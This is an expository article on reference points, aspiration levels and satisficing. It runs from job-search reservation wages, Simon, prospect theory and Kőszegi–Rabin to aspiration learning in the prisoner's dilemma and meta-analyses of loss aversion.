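# Reference points and satisficing in human choice and in evolutionary game theory

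## Thresholds in choice and the games used to study them

People often judge an outcome by comparing it with what they had before, what they expected, or what they were aiming for. A *reference point* is the outcome from which a person measures gains and losses. An *aspiration level* is the lowest payoff a person treats as satisfactory. *Satisficing* means taking the first option that meets the aspiration level, or keeping a current action that meets it, without seeking the best. Psychologists and economists developed these ideas to describe individual decisions. Game theorists use the aspiration level to model players who keep a strategy while its payoff meets that level and drop it when it does not. Researchers have not settled how closely the thresholds measured in people resemble the ones in these models.

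A worker who lost a job paying $1,000 a week is offered one paying $940. The worker may feel the $60 difference as a loss, and may also turn the offer down as not good enough and keep looking. The first reaction depends on the old wage. The second depends on the lowest pay the worker would accept in a suitable job, which economists call the reservation wage. Davis and Krolikowski (2024), in *Reservation Wages Revisited*, surveyed about 2,500 permanently laid-off workers in Illinois about their reservation wages. Early in unemployment, the average answer was about 4% below the wage on the lost job. It then fell by about 0.3% for each further week without work.

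With those averages, the lowest acceptable wage in the example is about $960. The worker accepts an offer of $980, even though it is a loss of $20, and refuses $940. Ten weeks later the lowest acceptable wage has fallen to about $930, so the worker would take $940, although it is still just as far below the old wage.

So a reference point changes how a person values an outcome, while an aspiration level decides whether the person stops or switches. One number can do both jobs, as when somebody refuses any pay cut at all, but it need not. In the Illinois survey the ratio of acceptable wage to old wage varied a great deal between people, with a standard deviation of about 33%, so for many workers the two numbers were well apart. The acceptable wage that workers stated early on was also a better predictor of their pay in the next job than the old wage was. (The survey recorded what people used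 to earn and what they would accept. It did not record whether anyone experienced the difference as a loss.)

A reference point and an acceptance threshold can also influence each other. König, Manning and Petrongolo (2024), in *Reservation wages and the wage flexibility puzzle*, found that in Britain and Germany reservation wages, the lowest wages workers will accept, rise and fall only moderately with the business cycle, about as much as wages do. Several standard job-search models that fit the behaviour of wages make reservation wages vary too much. The mismatch disappears when the models let past pay act as a reference point that influences reservation wages. This evidence is indirect because it comes from fitting a model to averages.

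A reference point may also change over time. In *Reference-Dependent Job Search*, DellaVigna, Lindner and colleagues model the reference point as recent income. People who have just lost their jobs are far below it and search hard. They search less as they get used to the lower income, then harder again as a cut in benefits approaches. The reference point in this model affects how hard workers search, which is separate from which offers they would accept.

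### Origins of the two ideas

In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), the economist Herbert Simon objected to the standard model of a decision-maker who knows every option, assigns a value to every possible outcome and picks the best. He saw no evidence that people make such calculations in complex situations, and proposed a much cruder scale with two values, satisfactory and unsatisfactory. The boundary between them is the aspiration level, a term he took from psychology.

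Simon's example was a person selling a house who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers of $16,000 and $25,000 would both be satisfactory, though any sensible seller would prefer $25,000. Simon replied that the seller may never have to choose between them, because offers come one at a time and the seller has to accept or reject each before seeing the next. The seller therefore needs only an acceptance price, and accepts the first offer above it.

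Satisficing can save a lot of effort. Simon tried the idea on two middle-game chess positions, where a sequence of sixteen moves might allow about 10²⁴ legal variations. A player who looks only for a line leading to a clearly won position, and stops on finding one, could examine fewer than 100.

A chooser may find several satisfactory options or none. If there are several, the chooser can take the first one found. For cases where there are none, Simon suggested that the aspiration level changes, rising when satisfactory options are easy to find and falling when they are hard to find. For example, a seller who gets no acceptable offer lowers the price until some offer is acceptable. Simon also allowed for a more persistent chooser, who responds to failure mainly by searching more widely and leaves the aspiration level roughly unchanged. In 1956 Simon named the behavior "satisficing", a blend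 of "satisfy" and "suffice".

Using a threshold does not prove that someone is satisficing, as Simon's appendix shows. A seller who knew the probabilities of all future offers could calculate the best acceptance price for each day. It equals the sale price the seller can expect from waiting and setting the best acceptance prices from then on. That seller also takes the first offer above a threshold, but finds the threshold through full optimization. Simon thought real sellers instead start with a high acceptance price, watch what offers come in, and adjust.

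The Illinois workers fit the modest description better. Davis and Krolikowski found that in the standard search model, where workers calculate their thresholds, reservation wages start about 25% below the old wage and fall by about 0.6% a week. The workers' actual reservation wages started much higher and fell half as fast. The workers may have been adjusting by trial and error, or their old wage may have kept their demands high. Averages like these are consistent with both explanations.

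The reference point has a separate history. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published prospect theory, an account of risky choice in which people value gains and losses from a reference point instead of their total wealth. Losses weigh more heavily than gains of the same size, which is called *loss aversion*. The coefficient λ measures its strength. With λ = 2, a loss of $60 hurts as much as a gain of $120 pleases. The person in prospect theory still compares the options and takes the one with the highest value, whereas Simon's seller accepts an offer that is good enough without comparing it with others.

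### Games, payoffs and equilibrium

In a *game*, each player's result depends on the other players' actions as well as their own, whereas the offers a house seller receives do not depend on anyone else's aspirations. A player's *payoff* is a number that measures how good the result is for them, and a *payoff matrix* is a table of the payoffs for every combination of actions.

Everything below uses the *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which two players choose simultaneously whether to cooperate or defect. The standard letters for the payoffs are T for defecting on a cooperator, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for cooperating with a defector. The running example uses T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0.

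| Payoff to the player who… | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | R = 3 | S = 0 |
| defects | T = 4 | P = 1 |

A player scores one point more by defecting than by cooperating, getting 4 instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. If both players defect for this reason, they get 1 each instead of the 3 each they would get by both cooperating. Mutual defection is the game's only *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing alone. Mutual cooperation is not one, because either player could gain a point by defecting.

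In a *repeated game* the same players meet many times, so each can reward or punish what the other did earlier. The prisoner's dilemma began as a repeated game. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher persuaded two colleagues in early 1950 to play a game with this payoff structure 100 times in a row. Albert Tucker came up with the story about prisoners and their sentences to make the game easier for an audience of psychologists to follow. In the running example, two steady cooperators average 3 points a round, two players who take turns exploiting each other average 2, and two steady defectors average 1.

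The *stag hunt* and the pure *coordination game* also come up often. In the stag hunt, mutual cooperation pays best and cooperating alone pays worst. *Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) uses a version with R = 4, T = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, in which mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both Nash equilibria. Greed gives a player no reason to defect, since defecting on a cooperator pays 3 rather than 4, but fear of cooperating alone does. In the prisoner's dilemma, greed and fear both push toward defection. Neither is present in a pure coordination game, where players do well if they choose the same action and badly if they do not, as with driving on the left or the right.

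### How strategies spread

*Evolutionary game theory* is the study of how strategies become common or rare in a population. Biologists used it first, for traits whose success depends on how many other animals have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out that the evolution may equally be cultural. Strategies can spread because successful individuals have more offspring, because people copy others who are doing well, or through trial and error, when individuals change what they do after a poor result.

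In the running example, suppose a fraction x of a large population cooperates and everyone meets partners at random. A cooperator earns 3 with probability x and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3x. A defector earns 4 with probability x and 1 otherwise, for an average of 4x + 1(1 − x) = 3x + 1. Defectors therefore average one point more than cooperators at every value of x. If higher earners have more offspring or more imitators, defection takes over and the population's average payoff drops from 3 toward 1.

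Trial and error need not lead there, because an individual who asks only "was that good enough?" compares their own payoff with an aspiration level, written A, and not with anyone else's payoff. The defectors' one-point advantage therefore does not affect the decision.

### Which outcomes are good enough

The table applies three aspiration levels to the running example. A payoff counts as satisfactory if it meets or exceeds A.

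| Outcome for the player | Payoff | A = 0.5 | A = 2 | A = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a cooperator (T) | 4 | satisfactory | satisfactory | satisfactory |
| Mutual cooperation (R) | 3 | satisfactory | satisfactory | not |
| Mutual defection (P) | 1 | satisfactory | not | not |
| Cooperates with a defector (S) | 0 | not | not | not |
| *Outcomes satisfactory to both players* | | *mutual cooperation, mutual defection* | *mutual cooperation* | *none* |

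With A = 0.5, a player is dissatisfied only when exploited. Two such players can settle into mutual defection and have no reason to leave it, even though both could do better.

With A = 3.5, a player is satisfied only when exploiting the other. The two players can never be satisfied at the same time, because when one gets 4 the other gets 0. Taking turns would not help either, because each player would average only 2.

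In the middle case, which Izquierdo and colleagues also use, A = 2, and a player is content exactly when the other player cooperates, regardless of their own choice. Mutual cooperation is therefore the only outcome that satisfies both players, but it is not a Nash equilibrium. The only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection, which satisfies neither. Much of game theorists' interest in aspiration levels comes from this reversal. Whether players reach mutual cooperation depends on the learning rule, which determines how they react to an unsatisfactory payoff.

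Any aspiration level above 1 and up to 3 divides the payoffs into satisfactory and unsatisfactory in the same way as A = 2. To learn which column describes a real player, a researcher therefore only needs to find out which payoffs that player regards as good enough. The researcher needs a more precise value of A if the size of the shortfall also affects behavior, as it does in many of the models.

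The number 2 works differently as a reference point than as an aspiration level. Suppose a player measures gains and losses from 2 and counts losses double (λ = 2). The payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0 then have values of +2, +1, −2 and −4. Being exploited now looks much worse, but the order of the payoffs is the same. Defecting is still better against a cooperator (+2 versus +1) and against a defector (−2 versus −4), so a player who chooses the most valued action keeps defecting. A satisficer with A = 2 who is already in mutual cooperation keeps cooperating, because 3 is enough and the satisficer doesn't consider the extra point from defecting. Evidence that people have a reference point at some level is therefore not by itself evidence that they stop or switch at that level.

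Even if both satisfice, the job seeker sees the wage before accepting, whereas the player in a game learns the payoff only after acting, and that payoff depends partly on what the other player does. For example, a player with A = 2 who has just received 1 from mutual defection and switches to cooperation will next receive 3 if the other player switches in the same round, and 0 if the other keeps defecting.

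## Theories of individual choice with a reference point or an aspiration level

### Gains and losses in prospect theory

In prospect theory, a person treats each possible outcome as a gain or loss relative to the reference point, assigns it a value, and weights that value by how likely the outcome is. In the simplest version, a gain of x dollars has a value of x and a loss of x dollars has a value of −λx. The graph of this *value function* is two straight lines that meet at the reference point. When λ is above 1, the line for losses is steeper, so the graph has a kink at the reference point.

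A coin flip that wins $110 or loses $100 pays $5 on average. Someone with λ = 2 who measures gains and losses from their current wealth values it at ½ × 110 − ½ × 2 × 100 = −45, so they turn it down. They would risk losing $100 on a coin flip only if they could win more than $200.

The kink produces a refusal at any level of wealth, because the reference point moves with the person's wealth. An older explanation for this kind of caution, that an extra dollar matters less to a richer person, explains little about a bet this small. Economists often assume that utility grows with the logarithm of wealth, and a person with that utility would refuse this coin flip only if their total wealth was less than $1,100.

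If the reference point does not adjust when wealth changes, the choice can reverse. Suppose the same person has just lost $100 at cards and still measures gains and losses from what they had before the game. Walking away leaves them $100 down, which has a value of −200. The coin flip leaves them either $10 up or $200 down, for a value of ½ × 10 − ½ × 2 × 200 = −195. This is slightly better than −200, so they now take the bet.

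Kahneman and Tversky also made the value function flatter further from the reference point. The difference between losing $100 and losing $200 feels larger than that between losing $1,100 and losing $1,200. This flattening makes people cautious about gains but willing to gamble to avoid a loss. For example, if value grows with the square root of the amount, a sure gain of $50 (value 7.1) is better than an even chance of $100 (value 5). With λ = 2, a sure loss of $50 (−14.1) is worse than an even chance of losing $100 (−10). The full theory replaces probabilities with decision weights, which matter most for very likely and very unlikely outcomes.

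### Expectations as the reference point

Kahneman and Tversky usually took the reference point to be what a person currently has, though they allowed that an expectation or an aspiration could also serve as one. A theory that doesn't specify the reference point can explain almost any choice after the fact. In *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*, Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) proposed that the reference point is what the person recently expected to get. An employee who expected a salary of $60,000 and receives $50,000 feels a loss, even if they are richer than before.

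In their model, the utility of an outcome c given a reference point r is

u(c | r) = m(c) + n(c | r).

The first term is *consumption utility*, what the outcome is worth in itself. The second is *gain-loss utility*, which depends on how the outcome compares with what the person expected. In the simplest version, a gain adds η times its size and a loss subtracts ηλ times its size, where η is the weight a person puts on gains and losses alike. (With η = 1 and λ = 2, losing a dollar lowers total utility by 3 and gaining one raises it by 2, so the same λ makes a milder kink here than in prospect theory.) If the person expected several possible outcomes, they compare the actual outcome with each one and average the results, weighted by probability.

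The coin flip shows how an expectation can change a choice. The table gives the flip's total utility with η = 1 and λ = 2.

| | Takes the bet | Refuses the bet |
|---|---|---|
| Had expected to refuse | −40 | 0 |
| Had expected to take it | −47.5 | −60 |

Someone who did not expect to gamble refuses, as in prospect theory. Someone who had planned to gamble and backs out gives up an even chance of winning $110, a loss of ½ × 2 × 110 = 110, and avoids an even chance of losing $100, a gain of ½ × 100 = 50. Refusing therefore has a utility of −60, which is worse than the −47.5 from going ahead. In *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes*, Kőszegi and Rabin extended the model to money risks and derived the general result that people are less averse to a risk they expected to take.

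Both rows of the table describe a plan that the person would carry out if they expected to. Kőszegi and Rabin call such a plan a *personal equilibrium*. If a person has several such plans, Kőszegi and Rabin assume that the person picks the one with the highest utility, here the plan to refuse (a utility of 0 instead of −47.5).

Expectations also affect what people will pay. Suppose a shopper values a pair of shoes at $100 and expects them to be free with probability q and otherwise far too expensive, but the actual price is somewhere in between. With η = 1 and λ = 2, the most the shopper will pay is (200 + 100q)/3 dollars. That is $70 if the shopper thought the shoes had a 10% chance of being free, and about $97 if the shopper thought the chance was 90%. At a price of $80, a shopper who expected a 10% chance walks away, while one who expected a 90% chance buys because going without the shoes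 would feel like losing them.

How much a shopper will pay also depends on the price they expected. A shopper who was certain of buying the shoes for $60 would pay up to $120, more than the shoes themselves are worth to them. One who was certain of buying them for $30 would pay only up to $110, because any given price is further above what they expected.

Kőszegi and Rabin's other main example is a taxi driver deciding whether to work in the afternoon. Suppose the driver values the effort of an afternoon's driving at $100 and thought the afternoon was equally likely to pay very well or very badly. A driver who earned as much as expected in the morning will work if the afternoon pays at least $100. A driver who earned $50 less than expected will work for $90, because the extra income also reduces a loss. A driver who correctly expected a poor morning has no loss to reduce and so still requires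 $100.

In this example, the driver's reference point differs from the driver's acceptance threshold. The reference point is the income and effort the driver expected for the day. The threshold is the lowest afternoon pay the driver will accept, which the driver works out by comparing the utility of working with the utility of going home. So reference dependence can produce an acceptance threshold without satisficing.

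The model still requires a judgement about which expectations count. Kőszegi and Rabin use the beliefs a person held between first focusing on the decision and shortly before the outcome. Someone who has been thinking about the shoes for weeks compares the actual price with the range of prices they thought possible. Someone who first notices the shoes in the window may have only the price on the tag to compare with. When there is no uncertainty, a person who picks the best plan they can stick to behaves as if gains and losses did not matter, so the shopper buys the shoes if they cost less than $100.

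### Stopping at good enough

Simon's chooser takes the first option that meets the aspiration level A. How far an option exceeds A makes no difference, so the chooser does not need a value function with a particular shape.

Suppose options have values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the aspiration level A is 0.8. One option in five is good enough, so the chooser examines five options on average. If conditions get worse and nothing is worth more than 0.7, the chooser rejects everything until A falls. If conditions improve and almost every option is worth more than 0.8, the first option is nearly always good enough, and the chooser starts to raise A.

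Simon called this a "vague principle" and did not commit to a formula. Changing A in this way would tend to leave the chooser with at least one acceptable option, but not many. The principle does not determine how quickly A moves, or whether it rises as readily as it falls. A numerical prediction requires those details, and game theorists have added them in several ways.

Simon also applied the rule to choices with several goals. A person comparing jobs may care about salary, climate and how pleasant the work is, but have no rate at which they would trade one for another. Simon suggested setting an aspiration level for each and accepting a job that meets them all, so a very high salary does not make up for an unacceptable climate.

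The economist Reinhard Selten developed this idea into *aspiration adaptation theory*, first published with Heinz Sauermann in 1962. In Selten's account, people have several goals that they cannot compare or substitute for one another, and no utility function that combines them. They rank their goals by urgency, which determines the one they try to raise first. If their aspirations prove too high, they lower the goal they are most willing to compromise on.

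For example, a firm might care about profit and market share and have three possible plans.

| Plan | Profit | Market share |
|---|---|---|
| Low volume | $5 million | 20% |
| Medium volume | $4 million | 30% |
| High volume | $2 million | 40% |

The firm starts by aspiring to a profit of $3 million and a 20% share, which it can achieve. If market share is more urgent, it tries 25%, then 30%, and both are possible with the medium plan. It cannot get 35% without giving up its $3 million profit, so it raises its profit goal instead, to $4 million. It cannot raise either goal further, so it adopts the medium plan. If profit had been more urgent, it would have raised its profit goal to $5 million first and ended up with the low-volume plan. If it had started with goals of $5 million and 30%, which no plan offers, and had been more willing to lower its profit goal, it would have lowered that goal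 to $4 million and again chosen the medium plan.

The firm never has to decide how many dollars a percentage point of market share is worth. But it keeps raising its aspirations until it can find no plan that meets them, so it searches harder than a chooser who stops at the first plan that meets the original aspirations.

### Utility that jumps at the aspiration level

An aspiration level can also enter the calculations of someone who compares every option and picks the best. Diecidue and van de Ven (2008), in *Aspiration Level, Probability of Success and Failure, and Expected Utility*, added the overall probabilities of success and failure to ordinary expected utility. Success means reaching the aspiration level. If a person adds a for success and subtracts b for failure, the value of an option is

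expected utility + a × P(success) − b × P(failure).

Since one of the two must happen, this is the same as giving the person a utility function that jumps up by a + b at the aspiration level.

Suppose someone needs $100 to pay a bill. They value every dollar equally, and being able to pay the bill is worth an extra $30 to them. They can have $90 for certain, or flip a coin for $100 or $60. The coin flip pays only $80 on average, but the 50% chance of paying the bill adds $15, so it is worth $95 to them and they take it. Now suppose they can have $100 for certain, or flip a coin for $150 or $60. The coin flip pays $105 on average and is worth $120 to them with the same $15 added, but the sure $100 is worth $130 because it always pays the bill, so they take the sure amount. Whether they gamble in these examples depends on whether the safe option is enough to pay the bill.

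The probability of success can matter even when two bets have the same average and variance, a standard measure of risk. One bet has an 80% chance of winning $5 and a 20% chance of losing $20. The other has a 20% chance of winning $20 and an 80% chance of losing $5. Both average zero and have a variance of 100, so an investor who considers only average and variance is indifferent between them. A person whose aspiration is to avoid losing money prefers the first, which succeeds four times as often.

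A jump in satisfaction at the aspiration level also affects how people respond when that level rises. *Aspirations and the Development Treadmill* (Ray, 2016) considers parents who invest in their children's future wealth and get extra satisfaction if that wealth reaches a level set by the society around them. As that level rises, the parents first invest more to keep up. Once reaching it costs too much, their investment drops abruptly.

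A small example shows why. Suppose wealth z brings a benefit of z at a cost of z²/200. Without an aspiration, the best choice is z = 100. If parents also receive a bonus of 8 for reaching an aspiration A above 100, they aim for A as long as the resulting loss in net benefit, (A − 100)²/200, is less than 8, which is true when A is below 140. Parents with an aspiration of 120 or 135 therefore aim for exactly that level, while those with an aspiration of 150 choose 100. Ray's parents cannot lower A when it is too hard to reach, as Simon's chooser would, because their aspiration depends on how other people live.

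### Satisficing and the cost of search

Many economists would say that satisficing is just optimising with search costs included. A buyer who takes the first decent used car may have decided that further searching isn't worth the trouble. George Stigler used this example in an influential 1961 paper, where the buyer searches until the cost of one more search equals its expected return. In his Nobel lecture, Simon (1978) agreed that the two approaches can be formally equivalent and noted that the house-selling example had already shown this.

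The calculation is short when offers are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and each look costs c. Suppose the searcher has an offer worth z. Another look produces something better with probability 1 − z, and when it does, the average improvement is (1 − z)/2. The expected gain from looking again is therefore (1 − z)²/2. The searcher should continue while this is more than c and stop when it is less. Setting the two equal gives the threshold:

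z = 1 − √(2c).

With c = 0.02, the threshold is 0.8. The searcher then needs five looks on average, which cost 0.10 in total, and accepts an offer that averages 0.90. The average net payoff is 0.80, equal to the threshold. To an observer, this searcher looks the same as a satisficer with A = 0.8.

To use the formula, though, the searcher has to know the range of offers, how common each value is, and that neither will change. They also need to know the cost of a look in the same units as the offers. Simon's central argument in 1955 was that people generally do not know these costs and have no set of weights for comparing different kinds of payoff. The house seller would need "virtually complete information" about the probabilities of future offers. In the lecture, Simon added that the costs and returns of search are hard to estimate in just those situations that are too complex to optimise.

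A searcher who is wrong about the range of offers can lose a lot. Suppose the searcher believes that offers go up to 1, but they only go up to 0.7. The right threshold is then about 0.53. A searcher who sticks to 0.8 will never accept an offer and will keep paying for looks. A satisficer who started at 0.8 would lower the threshold after enough failures and eventually accept an offer, without learning the true range.

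A more sophisticated optimiser would also revise their beliefs after poor offers and lower their threshold, so a falling threshold does not prove satisficing either. Optimisers and satisficers differ more clearly when the cost of search changes. If they are told that the cost of a look has risen from 0.02 to 0.08, the optimiser's threshold drops from 0.8 to 0.6 before the next offer arrives. A satisficer who adjusts only to experience has no reason to change their threshold until the search goes badly or well.

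Simon accepted that, in the long run, adjusting aspirations might lead to the same choices as optimising with search costs. The objection that satisficing is just optimising with search costs is therefore fairly convincing for someone who has repeated the same kind of search many times under stable conditions, but much weaker for someone selling their only house. Even when the choices are the same, this doesn't show that anyone calculated the optimum.

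Another version of the objection is true by definition. One can always assign a utility of 1 to every acceptable option and 0 to everything else, and then describe the satisficer as maximising utility. This changes the description but not any prediction.

People can combine optimizing and satisficing. Simon distinguished between finding the best solution to a simplified problem and finding a good enough solution to a more realistic one, and counted both as satisficing. One of his own projects, on production planning, assumed that a firm's costs followed a quadratic formula because this made the best plan easy to compute. That plan was optimal under the assumption but at best satisfactory for the real firm. Similarly, a searcher who guesses that offers are evenly spread and applies z = 1 − √(2c) finds the best solution to a simplified problem.

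### Why natural selection might favour a movable reference point

None of these theories explains why people would value outcomes relative to a moving point. One proposal is that doing so makes the best use of a valuation system with limited precision. *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness* (Luis Rayo and Gary Becker, 2007) and *Evolution of Time Preferences and Attitudes toward Risk* (Nick Netzer, 2009) develop versions of this argument.

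Suppose an animal can feel only ten levels of satisfaction and has to choose between food sources worth 0 to 100. If the levels are evenly spaced, each covers a range of 10, so sources worth 43 and 48 feel the same and the animal picks between them at random. If most of the sources it finds are worth between 40 and 60, it would do better with eight levels in that range, each covering 2.5, and one level on either side. It could then tell 43 from 48, and although it could no longer tell 70 from 90, it would rarely need to.

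Satisfaction now rises steeply between 40 and 60 and hardly at all elsewhere. If the animal moves to a richer area where most sources are worth 70 to 90, the steep part should move to that range. The animal's valuation is therefore most sensitive around the values it usually encounters and less sensitive further away, as in prospect theory.

When the number of levels is large, Netzer's version gives an exact formula for the best spacing. Let f be the frequency of options with a given value, and w the distance between neighbouring levels. The expected loss from confusing two options, per unit of value, is proportional to f²w², because both options must fall in the same gap and a wider gap allows a larger mistake. Minimising the total loss with a fixed number of levels makes the steepness of the valuation proportional to f^(2/3).

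In Rayo and Becker's simplest model, the best valuation is a single step at a threshold, so that outcomes above it feel good and outcomes below it feel bad. The threshold depends on what the individual could expect to achieve, so it changes with past success and with how well others are doing. This two-level valuation is close to Simon's scale of satisfactory and unsatisfactory. But Rayo and Becker's individual still picks the option most likely to exceed the threshold, rather than stopping at the first one that seems good enough.

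The argument explains sensitivity around a movable point better than it explains loss aversion. If typical options are spread symmetrically around the reference point, the valuation is equally steep just above and just below it. Under Netzer's formula, a valuation twice as steep below the reference point would require options just below it to be about 2.8 times as common as options just above it. It is not obvious why that would generally be true, so loss aversion probably needs some further explanation, for example that losing food can kill an animal while gaining the same amount only makes it somewhat better fed. The argument also doesn't determine how fast the reference point should move, and it is hard to test because nobody can observe the choices that shaped human valuation.

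### Predictions that separate the theories

A kink and a jump at the same level can be hard to tell apart in ordinary choices, since both make people dislike falling short. They differ in how much a person gains from a small improvement near the threshold. The table shows this gain for a $2 improvement when the threshold is $100.

| Improvement | Kink, λ = 2 | Jump | Satisficing |
|---|---|---|---|
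| $96 to $98 | +4 | +2 | still unacceptable |
| $99 to $101 | +3 | +2 plus the jump | becomes acceptable |
| $102 to $104 | +2 | +2 | still acceptable |

If there is a kink at the threshold, an extra $2 adds 4 units of value below it and 2 above it. If there is a jump, an extra $2 adds the same value on either side, but much more when it carries the outcome across the threshold. In *No aspiration to win?*, Diecidue, Levy and van de Ven (2015) used lotteries to look for a jump at zero, where researchers often assume the aspiration level lies, and did not find one. This is evidence against an aspiration level at zero, but people could still have one elsewhere.

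To test whether people's reference point is what they expect or their current wealth, an experimenter has to change what they expect without changing what they have. In *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026) asked people how many transcription tasks they would do for a 50% chance of being paid $0.20 per task. Otherwise, they would get a fixed amount however much they worked. That amount was likely to be $20 in one condition and likely to be nothing in the other.

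The fixed payment gives no direct reason to work harder. If people measure gains and losses from their current wealth, they should choose the same number of tasks in both conditions. In Kőszegi and Rabin's model, someone who expects $20 feels earning $10 from the tasks as a loss, so a loss-averse person works more when $20 is likely. A person with λ below 1, who weighs gains more heavily than losses, should work less. Campos-Mercade and colleagues estimated that about a quarter of their subjects weighed gains more heavily. Because the two responses offset each other, the average effect could be small even if expectations influenced almost everyone.

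Satisficing is easiest to recognise when people can look at more options without spending time, effort or money. Suppose two options are worth 0.6 and 0.9. Someone with an aspiration level of A = 0.5 takes whichever they see first, if they can stop there. A person who compares values would look at both and choose 0.9, whatever the order and whatever their reference point. If looking further does take time, effort or money, an optimiser may also stop at 0.6, so experimenters have to control or measure how much it takes.

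A satisficer who has an acceptable option keeps it even after learning of a better one that they could switch to without effort or expense, while a person whose value function has a kink or a jump switches. The same difference appears in the prisoner's dilemma with A = 2.

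## Laboratory experiments on reference-dependent choice

### The original choice problems

Kahneman and Tversky based prospect theory on people's answers to short, hypothetical choice problems. The table shows one pair of these problems, with amounts in Israeli pounds. In both, the researchers first asked people to imagine that they had just received some money.

| | Received first | Sure option | Gamble | Chose the sure option |
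|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 1,000 | gain 500 | even chance of gaining 1,000 or nothing | 84% |
| Version 2 | 2,000 | lose 500 | even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing | 31% |

The final amounts are the same in both versions: 1,500 for certain, or an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. People who cared only about the final amount would choose the same way in both. Most people chose the certain option in the first version and gambled in the second, which suggests that they measured gains and losses from the amount they had after receiving the money.

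Kahneman and Tversky (1979) used 20 problems. Their participants were students and university staff in Israel, Sweden and the United States, and between 64 and 141 people answered each problem. In *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, Ruggeri and colleagues (2020) gave 17 of the problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries, after converting the amounts to current local money. Unlike in 1979, each participant answered all 17.

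Most of the theory's predictions concern the difference between two problems, as in the table. When Ruggeri and colleagues pooled the countries' data, 12 of 13 such comparisons went in the same direction as in the original 1979 study. Ten, including the one in the table, did so in every country. However, 77% of the effects measured in individual countries were weaker than the original.

The three less reliable comparisons all tested whether people's preference between a safer and a riskier option reverses when gains become losses. This reversal appeared in all 19 countries when people chose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, but in only three when they chose between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. People were almost evenly split on the second problem for both gains and losses, so there was no preference to reverse.

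The replication is good evidence that people judge outcomes from a reference point, but it does not test loss aversion, because none of its 17 problems includes a bet that could end in either a gain or a loss. When every outcome is a loss, λ multiplies the value of both options equally, so it does not affect which is better.

### The size of λ

Measuring λ requires bets with both a possible gain and a possible loss, such as the coin flip in the last section. Tversky and Kahneman published the best-known estimate, 2.25, in 1992. It is the median for 25 graduate students who made hypothetical choices.

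Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, collected 607 estimates of λ from 150 articles. They put the mean at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true mean is between 1.820 and 2.102. Individual estimates vary much more than this interval, which describes only the uncertainty about the mean. In an earlier version of the analysis, Brown, Imai and colleagues (2021) reported that about 94% of the estimates were above 1. The median was 1.69, lower than the mean because a minority of the estimates were very high.

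The 607 estimates do not all use the same definition of loss aversion. Brown and colleagues list six in their online appendix. One compares the value of losing an amount with the value of winning it, while another compares how steep the value function is just below and just above the reference point. These two definitions give the same λ if the value function is two straight lines, but they can differ if it is curved.

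Walasek, Mullett and Stewart (2018), in *A Meta-Analysis of Loss Aversion in Risky Contexts*, found a much lower average of 1.31. They used only published experiments that had bets mixing gains and losses and for which they could get the raw data. This left 19 estimates from 17 articles. They fitted the same version of prospect theory to all the data instead of relying on each article's own estimate. Only six of the 19 estimates showed statistically significant loss aversion, according to Zeif and Yechiam (2022), in *Loss aversion (simply) does not materialize for smaller losses*.

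Walasek and colleagues have few estimates, but these are easier to compare with one another. Brown and colleagues cover far more research, including field studies, though they mix methods and definitions. Both averages are above 1, so the disagreement is mainly about whether losses count about a third more than gains or about twice as much.

Averaging λ across people can also exaggerate loss aversion, because λ is a ratio. Zeif and Yechiam give the example of one person who weighs losses twice as heavily as gains (λ = 2) and another who does the opposite (λ = 0.5). Their biases are equal and opposite, but their average λ is 1.25.

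### Whether loss aversion depends on the stakes

Several researchers have found little or no loss aversion when the amounts are small. Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 with a very large sample. Zeif and Yechiam report that the average loss-aversion coefficient, λ, was above 1 in all of Mrkva and colleagues' studies of risky choices, even for losses of 2 to 7 euros, and above 2.25 in most.

Zeif and Yechiam argue that the method produced much of this result. Mrkva and colleagues showed people lists of coin flips with the same gain but increasing losses. In one list, the gain was always $100 and the losses were $10, $25, $50 and $100. The estimate of λ is the gain divided by the smallest loss the person refuses to risk. Someone who refuses all four bets gets a λ of 10, but the list has no losses above $100, so it can't measure a λ below 1 with similar precision. Zeif and Yechiam calculate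 that answering at random would give an average λ of about 3.5.

The order of the bets may matter too. When the losses increase steadily, people may treat the list as a test with one best answer and accept only the most favourable bet. Zeif and Yechiam first repeated one of the original lists, with a gain of $6, and found an average λ of 1.59. Putting the same bets in random order reduced it to 1.32. When they also changed the losses to between $4 and $8, centred on the gain, it fell to 0.92.

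They then tried larger amounts, again with balanced lists in random order. The table shows how many people accepted an even chance of winning or losing the same amount.

| Amount won or lost | Accepted the bet |
|---|---|
| $6, hypothetical | 51% |
| $6, real money | 69% |
| $10, hypothetical | 64% |
| $20, hypothetical | 50% |
| $40, hypothetical | 35% |
| $100, hypothetical | 34% |

Most people took the bet at $10 and refused it at $40. In these experiments, the average loss-aversion coefficient λ was 1.16 for losses around $40 and 1.64 for losses around $100.

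The real-money result is hard to interpret because the experiment measures λ only if the researcher already knows the reference point. To make real losses possible, Zeif and Yechiam first gave each participant $8. Participants who already regarded the $8 as their own would see losing $6 as a real loss, but those who still counted from what they had before the experiment would see it as a smaller gain.

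If people are neutral about $20 and cautious about $100, the value function lacks the kink that prospect theory assumes at the reference point. Losses would start to outweigh gains only at larger stakes. As noted earlier, ordinary caution about large sums does little to explain why people refuse a $100 bet.

Experiments that change one feature at a time suggest that a λ of 2 is too high for small bets. They are better evidence here than Brown and colleagues' finding that few features of a study's design were substantially correlated with its estimate of λ. Lists of this kind are among the most popular ways to measure loss aversion, and if most studies share a bias, comparing them may not reveal it.

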